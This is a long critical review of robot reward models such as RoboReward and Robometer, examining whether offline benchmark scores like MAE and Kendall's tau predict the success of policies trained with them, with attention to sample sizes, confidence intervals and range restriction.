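RoboReward trains the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples to produce RoboReward 4B and RoboReward 8B. The test set, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, with instructions that don't appear in the training data. One person checked each test label and threw out the episode if the label looked wrong. However, seeing GPT-5 mini's reasoning next to the video may have made the checker more likely to agree with the label.

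Lee and colleagues ranked 22 models on the benchmark. These are seven of them, with their errors on two of the subsets. The Berkeley Bridge subset uses the WidowX, the same type of arm the team used in its real-robot test.

| Rank | Model | Overall MAE | RoboArena | Berkeley Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.530 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.910 |
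| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.750 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.980 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 | 1.430 |

If all five grades were equally common, random guessing would give an MAE of 1.6 and answering 3 every time would give 1.2. By that standard, the last model on the list did about as well as random guessing, and four of the 22 models did worse than answering 3 every time.

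The errors vary a great deal between subsets. RoboReward 8B has an MAE of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.394 on a set where two arms unfold a towel. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL into RoboReward 8B reduced the overall error by a quarter, but it raised the error from 0.700 to 1.200 on Austin VIOLA, a set of household tasks such as making coffee.

The overall score also gives each of the 23 subsets equal weight. RoboArena, the subset with natural failures, has 1,000 episodes but counts only as much as a wheelchair-arm subset with 19. This weighting affects the ranking. GPT-5 mini, which helped make and check the labels, is second overall but fifth on RoboArena. Gemini 3 Pro drops from fifth overall to 18th on RoboArena.

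When the 4B model was trained without the manufactured failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena, where the failures are natural, barely changed (0.806 with them, 0.797 without). Lee and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that the manufactured failures help the model generalise beyond RoboArena's single type of robot. A model trained only on successes from a WidowX arm may well give a 5 to anything that arm does, which would make it useless as a reward there. Training a policy with each version of the model would have shown whether the overall error or the RoboArena error matters more for policy performance, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

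Scores on the benchmark also depend on how the evaluation is run. *Robo2Process* (2026) reports RoboArena errors of 0.996 for RoboReward 8B and 1.089 for RoboReward 4B before any further training, compared with 0.768 and 0.806 in the original paper. For the 8B model, the difference is almost as large as the overall gap between first and 11th place. Liang and colleagues, in their survey of robotic reward models, treat how a model is queried and what evidence it receives as part of the evaluator, since both change the results.

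### Two tasks on a real arm

For the real-robot test, Lee and colleagues used a WidowX arm and a diffusion policy trained on BridgeData V2, a large set of recordings from the same type of arm. The two tasks were to pick up a toy monkey and put it on a yellow towel, and to pull out a drawer. The base policy almost always failed at both. DSRL then trained for 6,000 steps with each reward, or at least 86 attempts of at most 70 steps each. The reward came only at the end of each attempt. A person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while the two models gave grades from 1 to 5.

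| Reward | Overall MAE on RoboRewardBench | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 5% and 10% on the monkey task differ by one success. The advantage of RoboReward 8B over Gemini Robotics-ER is much larger, with eight more successes on the monkey task and seven more on the drawer task. But the paper reports no repeated training runs, so a second run with the same reward might have produced a different success rate.

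RoboReward 8B provided a usable reward for tasks and settings that were absent from its training data. The arm did appear in that data, which included 3,826 examples from the Berkeley Bridge recordings.

With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER, success on the drawer task rose from 10% to 45%, which is more than the "only minimal improvement" Lee and colleagues describe. The model helped a lot on this task and hardly at all on the other, and no one could have predicted that difference from its overall MAE.

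Gemini Robotics-ER made mistakes in both directions on the drawer task. It gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper toppled over beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When the team asked it to describe the video, the description it generated had the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box. It gave a 2 to an attempt that did open the drawer, and its description of that video stopped before the pull. On the monkey task, it gave a 5 to an attempt that ended with the monkey apparently still hanging above the towel. If it did this often, a policy could have received the top score without releasing the monkey, which might explain the poor result on that task. The drawer policy improved despite such errors, which illustrates Zhang and colleagues' warning that a better policy doesn't prove that the reward tracks progress faithfully.

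### Is the benchmark a meaningful proxy?

Lee and colleagues conclude that benchmark progress is "a meaningful proxy for real-world usefulness". Their real-robot evidence for this is the ordering of two models, which a metric unrelated to policy success would get right half of the time. The ordering held on both tasks, but these are not independent tests, because a generally better reward is likely to produce the better policy on both. The human reward also did best, but human judgment was already the standard for success.

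The simulation can't fill this gap because its correlation was computed across checkpoints of one model, with error measured on the same tasks that the policies had to learn. RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER differ in architecture, training data and probably size, and their scores are averages over many robots. Gemini Robotics-ER is more accurate on five of the 23 subsets. On Berkeley Bridge, the subset closest to the real test, it is less accurate by 0.230, which matches the overall ranking.

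Lee and colleagues did not train a policy on GPT-5 mini's grades, which would have been a much harder test of whether accuracy predicts policy success. GPT-5 mini's overall error is only 0.026 higher than RoboReward 8B's, but its error on Berkeley Bridge, which uses the WidowX arm, is 0.240 lower. If overall error is the better predictor, the two models should train about equally good policies on a WidowX, but if error on the same arm is, GPT-5 mini should train a much better one. Some of its lead on Bridge may come from its part in making the labels.

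The real-robot results don't provide a basis for predicting the size of a gain either. RoboReward 8B's error is 0.241 lower than Gemini Robotics-ER's, and its success rate on the monkey task is 40 points higher. At that rate, removing RoboReward's remaining error of 0.665 would add another 110 points, but the human reward added only 25.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) provides some independent support for the general idea. It tested two reward models, including Robometer, on about 10,000 recorded attempts for each of four groups of simulated tasks. Both models did poorly on the Goal group, where reinforcement learning also brought the smallest gain. The paper attributes the small gain to the poor reward, which is plausible. However, the comparison is between tasks, not reward models, and some tasks may be harder both to judge and to learn.

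Newer models score better than RoboReward 8B on its own benchmark. *FLORA* (2026) reports an MAE of 0.40 for its reward model and 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra. Other metrics rank the same models differently, so it matters in practice whether a lower MAE makes a better reward. In *FLORA*'s comparison, RoboReward beats Robometer on MAE, 0.665 to 0.75, but loses on trajectory ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.47 against 0.655. Liang and colleagues' Robometer paper reports the 0.75 for a version that was trained only on RoboReward's data and gives the same five grades. LLM-as-a-Verifier, a general-purpose method, has a slightly higher MAE than RoboReward 8B, at 0.72, but *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) finds it better at telling which of two attempts from RoboRewardBench made more progress.

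## Rewards trained on four kinds of failure data: correlations of 0.40 and 0.24

Lee and colleagues found their correlation of 0.83 in a simulator. The most direct published test on a real robot, in *The Right Kind of Wrong* (November 2026), found much weaker correlations. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained 15 policies, one for each combination of five rewards and three tasks. Policy success had a correlation of 0.40 with trajectory ranking and 0.24 with ROC-AUC. Neither is statistically significant, but 15 policies are too few to distinguish no relation from a fairly strong one, and several features of the study probably lowered the correlations. The lack of significance is therefore not evidence that offline metrics are useless.

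### Four ways to collect failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models give too much reward because they learn mostly from successes. They found that three leading models over-rewarded unsafe contact, poor execution and shortcuts that only look like finishing the task. Even a modest amount of real failure data reduced these false positives. But failures are expensive to record on a robot, so the main question for Thiruvenkadam and colleagues was which data to pay for. They compared four sources at different prices.

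| Source | Procedure | Who grades the attempt | Collected per task | Used in the robot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching | An operator guides the arm through a failure by hand, resets the objects and replays the motion on camera | A person | 5 | 5 |
| Policy rollouts | The robot tries the task with π0, the policy that the rewards will later train | A person | about 20 | 10 |
| Human video | A person fails the task by hand in the same scene | A person | 20 | 10 |
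| Reconstructed simulation | A script spoils a successful demonstration in a simulated copy of the scene | The simulator | 30 | 10 |

The script for the simulated failures might leave the gripper open, stop the arm halfway or release the object too early. The simulator gives 0.2 for each of five milestones the arm reaches in order, such as touching the object or lifting it. People graded the other attempts on the same scale from 0 to 1.

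The team adapted a separate copy of Robometer-4B to each source of failure data. Robometer-4B is the reward model that learns from both progress labels and comparisons between attempts. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole model. All four training sets included the same successful robot demonstrations, so they differed mainly in their failures. The unadapted model served as a fifth reward. The team also added graded examples from each source to a GVL prompt for GPT-4o, but these barely changed its offline scores.

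The offline benchmark contains 50 recorded attempts at each of five tabletop tasks, half by π0.5 and half by MolmoAct2, two other robot policies. None came from π0, the policy that the rewards had to train, so the benchmark measures how accurately a reward grades other policies' mistakes. This mismatch is usually worse for anyone who picks a reward from a public benchmark, because the tasks and the robot can also differ, whereas here they stayed the same.

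The robot test covered three of the five tasks: removing the lid from a pot (easy), pouring a cup's contents into a box (medium) and stacking cups (hard). For each combination of task and reward, the team ran DSRL on π0 once, with 10,000 steps of interaction, and judged the resulting policy in 20 blind trials. All runs on a task started from the same warm-up recordings.

### What the policies did

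With the unadapted reward, the policies succeeded in 80% of trials on Remove Lid, 35% on Pour and 5% on Stack Cups, averaging 40%. With the adapted rewards, the average ranged from 60% to 73.3%, and was highest for kinesthetic teaching. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues conclude that every data source improves on the unadapted reward, and that the sources that are easier to collect are competitive with the hardest one.

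Much of the improvement probably comes from one task, Stack Cups. π0 stacked the cups in 45% of trials before any training, and training with the unadapted reward made it far worse at this task. A reward that matched the unadapted one on the other two tasks but left Stack Cups at 45% would average 53.3%, which is two-thirds of the way from the unadapted average of 40% to the weakest adapted average.

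The gap between the best and worst adapted averages is also small, at 44 successes against 36 in 60 trials each, and could easily be chance. If the four adapted rewards trained about equally good policies, no offline metric could have ranked them by policy success.

### Stack Cups and Pour

Stack Cups is the study's clearest case of a bad reward. On a benchmark recording, the unadapted Robometer predicted about 0.5 progress before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups in the scene were already stacked. The team attributes this to Robometer rewarding the scene rather than the task. The drop from 9 successes in 20 trials to 1 is too large to attribute to chance variation between trials.

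It is less clear how the error harmed the policy. A constant error of 0.5 throughout an attempt doesn't make a failure look better than a success of the same length, so the policy must have learned from how the score changed as the arm moved. Perhaps the score fell whenever the arm disturbed the cups, which would have taught the policy to leave them alone, but the paper doesn't describe the failed attempts in enough detail to check this.

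The Pour task seems to show the opposite, because a reward that looked poor offline worked well in training. On one failed attempt, which a person had graded 0.4, the unadapted Robometer's prediction rose to 0.77 just because the cup moved. The version adapted with kinesthetic failures ended close to 0.4. Simulated failures hardly helped on this recording, and the version adapted with them stayed close to the unadapted one. Yet the policy trained with that version succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 35% for the unadapted reward.

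This example is much weaker than Stack Cups. One policy succeeded 12 times and the other 7, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, notes that two methods 20 percentage points apart are not statistically distinguishable with 20 trials each. A second training run could also have come out differently. In another robot study, *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026), five training runs of a single method on a cable task succeeded in 4, 11, 7, 9 and 6 of 20 trials.

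Even if the gain on Pour is real, the offline evidence for it comes from one recording of another policy. The unadapted reward scores a moving cup too highly, but this matters only if π0 moves the cup that way while learning. The simulated failures may have corrected a mistake that π0 makes but that doesn't appear in this recording.

### What 15 points can show

The p-value for the correlation of 0.40 is 0.139, so if trajectory ranking had nothing to do with policy success, 15 points would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 14% of the time. The p-value for ROC-AUC is 0.391.

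A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well. Correlations can't go above 1, which makes their errors lopsided, so the usual method first converts r to a scale where the errors are roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(N − 3)

For r = 0.40 and N = 15, Fisher's z is 0.424 and its standard error is 0.289. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.142 to 0.989, which corresponds to correlations from −0.14 to 0.76. The interval for the ROC-AUC correlation of 0.24 runs from −0.31 to 0.67.

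So the data are compatible with a metric that has a slightly negative correlation with policy success and with one that predicts it fairly well. More data points would narrow the range, but slowly.

| Number of points | 95% interval around r = 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 15 | −0.14 to 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.05 to 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 |

With 15 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.6, a study of this size would still fail to find a significant correlation about one time in three. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would require about 47 points, or 16 rewards on each of the three tasks.

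The study also can't show that trajectory ranking is the better of the two metrics. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues write that it tracks policy success "slightly better", which is true of their 15 points. But *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that separating two correlations 0.1 apart takes about 457 pairs of measurements, and these two are 0.16 apart.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes that the points are independent, but each adapted reward is one model that contributes three points, one for each task, so an unusual flaw in the model can affect all three.

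### Three tasks and a human label

The correlation of 0.40 pools three tasks of different difficulty, so it doesn't show which reward is best for training a robot to pour. All five rewards brought success on Remove Lid to at least 70%, probably more because the task is easy than because of the rewards.

Pooling results across tasks can hide a relation that holds within every task. Suppose three rewards have Kendall's tau values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on an easy task, and the policies trained with them succeed in 80%, 85% and 90% of trials. On a hard task, the same rewards have values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and their policies succeed in 40%, 45% and 50% of trials. The correlation is 1 on each task, but −0.63 when the six points are pooled.

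Pooling can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within any single task, and this may have affected the 0.83 too. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues report only the pooled coefficients, so we can't tell whether pooling raised or lowered the correlation here. Separate coefficients for each task would not have helped much, because with five points, even a correlation of 0.80 has a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.99.

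After each attempt, the team also combined Robometer's progress scores with a human reward of −1 for every step and 0 when the attempt ended in success. The human reward is always correct and is the same for every version of Robometer. In Lee and colleagues' robot test, a human success label on its own trained the best policies. Adding one here probably made the effects of the five rewards more similar, so Robometer's errors mattered less than they would have without it. In their own DSRL runs, Liang and colleagues instead used Robometer to determine when an attempt had succeeded.

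The paper doesn't state how much weight each part received, so the size of this effect is hard to judge. The human label didn't remove the model's influence, since success on Stack Cups collapsed even with correct labels for every attempt.

### A narrow range of rewards

The team used the offline benchmark to choose which rewards to test on the robot, then compared scores from the same benchmark with policy success. For each source, they chose the amount of data and the training seed that did best on the 250 rollouts.

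This removed some of the most interesting cases, since the robot never trained with the rewards that adaptation made worse offline. With 10 policy rollouts per task, the adapted reward was as good offline as the one trained on five kinesthetic attempts, but with 20 it was worse than the unadapted model. Simulated failures helped up to 10 per task, but at 25 to 30 they also made the reward worse than no adaptation. More data also meant more training steps, so longer training, rather than the data, may have caused the decline.

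A correlation shrinks when the range of one variable is narrowed. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, show this with waist measurements and body mass index, which had a correlation of 0.82 in one sample. When they divided the same people into four bands of body mass index, the correlation within every band was smaller. The line relating the two measurements would be the same in each band, apart from chance differences, but it explained a smaller share of the variation.

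If the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the new spread divided by the old one. Doubling the spread of offline scores would raise a correlation of 0.40 to 0.66. In the other direction, shrinking the spread to 29% of its original width would reduce 0.83 to 0.40. The two studies used different metrics and learning setups, so this doesn't show that range explains the gap between them. It does show that two correlations this far apart can come from the same underlying relation.

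Educational testing has long faced this problem. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts how the British psychologist Cyril Burt criticised the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance exam by how well it predicts the order of merit among the students it admitted. An exam can screen out weak applicants well even if its scores barely predict who will come first among those admitted. The offline benchmark acted as an entrance exam for Robometer's adapted versions, and the correlation of 0.40 comes mostly from the versions that passed.

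Choosing rewards by their benchmark scores also inflates the scores of those chosen, because the best of several candidates usually scores well partly by chance. The inflation is uneven because the number of candidates differed. With three seeds for each amount of data, the kinesthetic reward was the best of three and the policy-rollout reward the best of nine, while the unadapted reward was the only candidate of its kind. Using a fresh set of rollouts for the final comparison would have avoided this inflation.

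When rewards have similar accuracy, though, a metric that detects a different kind of error may still tell them apart. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that grade text and write out their reasons. Their accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76%, and its correlation with the performance of the policies they trained was only 0.366. A stricter score, which counts a correct verdict only if the reasoning behind it also matches a reference, separated the same models much better and had a correlation of 0.947. That figure probably overstates how well the stricter score predicts performance, since it rests on a handful of models, some of which had been trained on a reward for matching the reference reasoning.

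### Broken rewards and good ones

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues conclude that offline metrics "catch a broken reward but do not reliably rank good ones". The first claim rests on one case, the unadapted Robometer on Stack Cups, which was the only one of the 15 combinations that was poor both offline and on the robot. Nobody had fixed a cut-off for "poor" in advance. If the three lowest of the 15 scores counted as poor, a metric unrelated to robot performance would still have a one-in-five chance of placing the broken reward among them.

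The offline metrics rated all four adapted rewards above the unadapted one, and all four trained better policies on average. But these results are much closer to one correct forecast than to four, because every comparison uses the same unadapted average, which one bad run on Stack Cups pulls down.

The second half of the conclusion fairly describes what the team could detect, but it goes too far as a claim about the metrics themselves, because the interval for the correlation reaches 0.76. Most of the study's limits, including the narrow range, the human label and the noise from single training runs, also lower the correlation, though the one outlier on Stack Cups probably raises it.

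Research on text models supports the overall pattern with somewhat more data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted worse policies, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good ones. This held only when the reward model and the policy had a common origin. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to help policies built on a different base model. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at choosing the best of 16 finished answers, which involves no policy training.

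*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was substantially less predictive of policy gains than the other versions of accuracy it tested, and the correlation was negative. RewardBench 2's test answers came from a pool of other models, much as the 250 robot rollouts came from other policies. A benchmark of π0's own attempts might therefore have predicted the robot results better, but the team didn't build one.

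*Grana* (2026) reports a more favourable result for offline metrics on robots. It used several reward models to score the same recordings of two tasks, inserting a star and moving a tube from a box to a rack, and then trained policies on the scored recordings. Across four reward sources, lower error on 50 unfamiliar tasks went with equal or higher success on both robot tasks. Policies trained with Grana's own reward succeeded 65.0% and 66.7% of the time, compared with 50.0% and 41.7% for the strongest competitors. A metric unrelated to success would rank four rewards correctly on one task one time in 24, or more often if ties count as correct. This is modest evidence that error can rank rewards, at least when the policy learns only from fixed recordings and can't discover flaws in the reward through trial and error.

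Thiruvenkadam and colleagues could run a sharper test with the rewards they already have. Based on their offline results, they advise against collecting more than about 10 easily collected failures per task, and recommend realistic graphics once there are that many simulated failures. No policy has been trained on the rewards that this advice rules out. One of these, the version adapted to 20 policy rollouts per task, scored below the unadapted model offline. If DSRL did just as well with that version, the low offline score would have been misleading and the advice would lose much of its support. If DSRL did much worse, offline metrics would have correctly identified a second bad reward, this time before a policy was trained on it.

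## Robometer and Large Reward Models: reward models compared by training policies

Lee and colleagues got their correlation of 0.83 from checkpoints of one model, and Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared five versions of another. But someone who wants to train a robot usually has to choose between finished models from different labs, which differ in size, training data and output format. Two papers from 2026 score several such models offline and also train policies with them. Liang and colleagues did this to test Robometer, and Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did it in *Large Reward Models* to test three models of their own. Each team was comparing its own work with other people's, which is a reason for caution when a rival model does badly.

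### Robometer's three outputs

Robometer is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL 4B. Its makers insert a learned marker after each frame of the video. At each marker, the model can draw on the instruction and the frames so far, but not on later ones, so it can score an attempt while the robot is still moving. Two outputs come from these markers. For progress, the model spreads its probability over ten bins between 0 and 1, and the score is the average

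progress = Σ pᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the centre of bin i and pᵢ is its probability. The success output is the probability that the task is complete at that frame. The preference output needs two videos, and gives the probability that one of them carries out the instruction better than the other.

Robometer has a preference output because failures are hard to label. A frame 30% of the way through a successful demonstration can get a label of 0.3, but in a failed attempt the arm might get halfway, drop the object and start again. It is still easy to tell that the demonstration is better, so Liang and colleagues train on pairs of clips. Some pairs contain a better and a worse attempt at the same task, and others contain an attempt at the right task and an attempt at a different one. In a third kind, one clip runs forwards and the other runs partly or wholly backwards, so that the arm appears to undo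 its work. The training set has over a million recordings from 21 types of robot.

Reinforcement learning uses only the progress and success outputs. Training on comparisons helps indirectly, by changing the model that all three outputs share. On recordings from new scenes, a version trained on progress alone had a Kendall's tau of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding recorded failures raised it to 0.64. VOC barely reflected this improvement, staying between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout.

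### The offline ranking

The new scenes come from three universities, and none of the models was trained on them. The models compared include VLAC, which predicts robot actions as well as progress, and ReWiND, a small progress model that the team retrained on Robometer's data.

| Reward model | VOC | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data only | 0.93 | 0.55 |
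| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| VLAC 8B | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ReWiND | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The second row suggests that the training method accounts for part of Robometer's lead, because that version had the same data as RoboReward.

Rankings like this depend on which release of a model is tested. In an earlier version of the paper, Liang and colleagues gave Robo-Dopamine a VOC of 0.08 and a tau of 0.11. The published version uses the newer Robo-Dopamine 2.0, which ranks just behind RoboReward. Robo-Dopamine also normally gets a picture of the goal, but it did not get one in this test.

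The team trained policies with only one rival reward model, RoboReward 4B, which had the highest tau of the rivals. Each policy experiment below therefore compares only two reward models, as Lee and colleagues' robot experiment did.

### Online reinforcement learning

For online learning, the team ran DSRL on π0 with a Franka arm at a cluttered table. One task was to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table, and the other was to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The team tested each policy in 20 trials.

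| Reward | Bowl | Corn and lid |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 20% | 20% |
| RoboReward 4B | 55% | 20% |
| Robometer | 85% | 70% |

On both tasks, the policies rank in the same order as the reward models' offline scores, but the size of the gap between the policies would have been hard to guess from tau values of 0.50 and 0.64. During training on the bowl task, Liang and colleagues counted 45 false positives and 6 correctly detected successes for RoboReward, and no false positives and 18 correctly detected successes for Robometer. These counts come from different attempts, since each policy was learning from its own reward. RoboReward often gave a 5 when the arm picked up the wrong object.

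These mistakes mattered more than usual because the reward model's output also determined when an attempt ended. With RoboReward, an attempt ended at a grade of 5; with Robometer, it ended at a success probability above 0.6. In the corn task, a detected success also moved the robot on to the lid. π0 tended to drop the corn near the pot, RoboReward often scored this as a success, and the trained policy kept dropping corn around the dish rack. The experiment therefore compares two complete systems for scoring, stopping and advancing, although RoboReward was designed only to grade finished attempts.

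One of the team's other offline tests came closer to predicting this failure. It pairs videos of successful attempts with the instructions for other tasks and checks whether the reward stays low. Robometer separated matching from mismatched pairs most clearly.

The team also used a simulator, where it was feasible to repeat training. They trained policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave, using three small versions of Robometer and five runs for each reward.

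| Training of the reward model | VOC | Kendall's tau | Success score minus failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| The same, with recorded failures | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Policies learned fastest with the last version, two to four times faster than with a reward given only for success. This is better evidence than the single runs on the real arm, but it can't show which metric to trust because that version scores best on all three metrics. Policies trained with the success-only reward eventually solve these tasks almost every time, so the result concerns learning speed, not the final success rate.

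Robometer also improved a planner called DreamZero, which predicts several possible futures as video and then acts. Picking the future with the highest progress score raised success from 20% to 70% in ten trials. This shows that Robometer is useful for selection, but no other reward model was tested, so the result can't be used to rank reward models.

### Learning from recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, using rewards to identify which actions were good. Liang and colleagues mixed expert demonstrations with failures on an SO-101, a type of robot arm that was not in Robometer's training data. The data for putting bread in an oven, for instance, included 30 successes and 45 failures. Averaged over two tasks, policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often as the best alternative.

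The order of the two reward models again matches their offline order. But although RoboReward scored much better offline than most models in the table, here it did only about as well as a plain reward at the end of each successful recording, which requires only labels that the team already had.

The mismatch was sharper in data filtering, although the offline measure was different. The team cut 50 long recordings of a two-armed robot into 615 clips, used each method to retrieve the 100 clips that best fitted an instruction, and fine-tuned π0.5 on them. The offline measure was the share of retrieved clips that showed the right task. Several methods did well on it, including STRAP, which is built for retrieving robot clips, and SigLIP, which compares images with text much as CLIP does. But on the two tasks where the team trained policies, those trained on Robometer's clips succeeded in 65%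 and 70% of trials, while no other method's policies succeeded in more than 15%.

The likely reason is that a clip can show the right task done badly. In a smaller check with known labels, each method picked five recordings of a robot opening a drawer. The recordings picked by SigLIP and STRAP all showed the right task, but each set included one failure. Using its progress output, Robometer picked three successes, two partial successes and no failures. Relevance alone doesn't measure the quality of the movement, which a policy also copies.

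RoboReward can't compare two videos directly, so its clips were ranked by VOC, whereas the successful Robometer policies used clips ranked by preference. Part of the difference may come from the ranking method. VOC is a strange criterion for choosing demonstrations because a clip scores high whenever its predicted progress rises steadily, even if it never rises far.

### Failure detection

The last use doesn't involve training a policy. The team took 100 recordings of a Franka arm, 70 of them failures, and flagged an attempt when its predicted progress stopped rising. They report average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.81 for Robometer, 0.74 for RoboReward 4B, 0.33 for GPT-5 mini and 0.16 for VLAC.

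F1 is a poor guide here because 70 of the 100 recordings are failures, so a detector that flags every attempt has a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. The published figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The paper lists an F1 of 0.48 for a baseline that measures the policy's uncertainty, but that baseline caught no failures, so its F1 should be zero if F1 is computed for detecting failures.

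The underlying rates are more informative. Robometer correctly identified 77% of failures and 70% of successes, compared with 69% and 63% for RoboReward. GPT-5 mini identified only 20% of failures but every success, while VLAC identified 95% of failures but only 10% of successes. Averaging the two rates ranks these four models in the same order as Kendall's tau. This gives some support for tau as a measure of how well a model tells good attempts from bad, but both scores are offline, so their agreement doesn't show that either predicts policy performance.

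Robometer beat RoboReward 4B in all of these uses wherever the two were compared. That is encouraging, but the wins are no more independent than those on Lee and colleagues' two robot tasks. They also don't favour one metric over another, because RoboReward 4B trails Robometer on VOC, tau and MAE. A comparison with RoboReward 8B would have been more informative, because MAE and tau rank it differently relative to Robometer.

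### Plain Qwen3-VL against its fine-tuned versions

Wu and colleagues ran that comparison, but their main experiment is simpler. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B into three reward models. The first estimates progress from the current frame in steps of 0.1. The second compares the current frame with an earlier one and returns 1 if the task has moved forward, −1 if it has moved back and 0 if the change is unclear. The third classifies the task as complete or incomplete. The progress labels are based on elapsed time, so a frame 30% of the way through a recording is labeled 0.3.

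Plain Qwen3-VL can give the same three kinds of answer without fine-tuning. The comparison is unusually clean because the architecture, output format and learning algorithm stay the same. The team started from a π0.5 policy fine-tuned on demonstrations and ran 30 rounds of PPO in ManiSkill3, a simulator that was not in the reward models' training data. Before PPO, the policy succeeded in 55.62% of trials.

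| Output | Offline metric | Plain Qwen3-VL | Fine-tuned | Policy success, plain | Policy success, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | MAE | 0.378 | 0.302 | 54.37% | 58.94% |
| Frame comparison | Kendall's tau | 0.257 | 0.296 | 53.31% | 56.56% |
| Completion | Accuracy | 69.23% | 69.38% | 57.63% | 57.00% |

Offline scores seem to predict policy performance here. The two outputs whose offline scores improved also trained better policies, and the one whose score hardly changed made little difference to the policy.

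The gaps are small, though, and each condition had only one training run. Every success rate in the table is a whole number of successes out of 1,600, which fits five rounds of testing in 320 copies of the simulator. With that many trials, two equally good policies can easily differ by up to 3.5 points by chance. The 4.57-point gain for progress is outside this range, and the 3.25-point gain for frame comparison is just inside it.

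Testing the same policy five times doesn't show how much the result would change if the policy were trained again. If repeated training runs with the same reward had a standard deviation of 2 points, differences of up to about 6.5 points would be unremarkable, and every gap in the table falls within that range. The paper's results can't rule out that much variation between runs.

The offline errors are also high compared with simple guesses. The team took eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording for training. If the test frames are spread in the same way, answering 0.5 every time gives an MAE of 0.273, which is better than the fine-tuned model's 0.302, and choosing one of the eleven levels at random gives 0.364, which is better than plain Qwen3-VL. MAE alone therefore gave no reason to expect the progress model to be worth training on. The model may be useful because it gets the order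 of scenes roughly right, even though it places them badly on the scale.

Adding the three fine-tuned rewards gave 55.31%, lower than any of them alone and about the same as the base policy. The three rewards favor somewhat different behavior. For example, the progress score rewards hovering near the goal, but frame comparison does not. Good offline scores for the individual rewards therefore don't guarantee that their sum will be a good reward. With only one run, though, the result could also be due to chance.

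### Four reward models on ManiSkill3

Wu and colleagues also trained policies on three reward models from other teams. The table shows their policy results beside the offline scores from the Robometer paper, where available. It has two columns of policy results because an earlier version of *Large Reward Models* reported different results.

| Reward | Kendall's tau | Policy success, earlier version | Policy success, latest version |
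|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | – | 56.88% | 55.62% |
| TOPReward | 0.13 | – | 51.06% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.47 | 59.06% | 53.37% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.64 | 56.56% | 57.37% |
| Fine-tuned progress model | – | 60.00% | 58.94% |

In the latest version, the three outside models rank in the same order by policy success as they do by tau and by VOC. A metric unrelated to policy success would match that order by chance one time in six.

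Knowing how the reward models ranked would not have prevented a wasted training run. RoboReward 8B ranked first of 22 models on RoboRewardBench, but the policy trained on it scored 2.25 points below the base policy. That drop is small enough to be noise, but it shows no improvement. TOPReward's policy lost 4.56 points, more than random variation in the test trials alone would explain. Only Robometer's policy finished above the base policy, and its 1.75-point gain is also well within the noise.

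This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, whose robot learned from a single RoboReward 8B score at the end of each attempt. In ManiSkill3, the policies received scores throughout each attempt, which RoboReward was not designed to provide.

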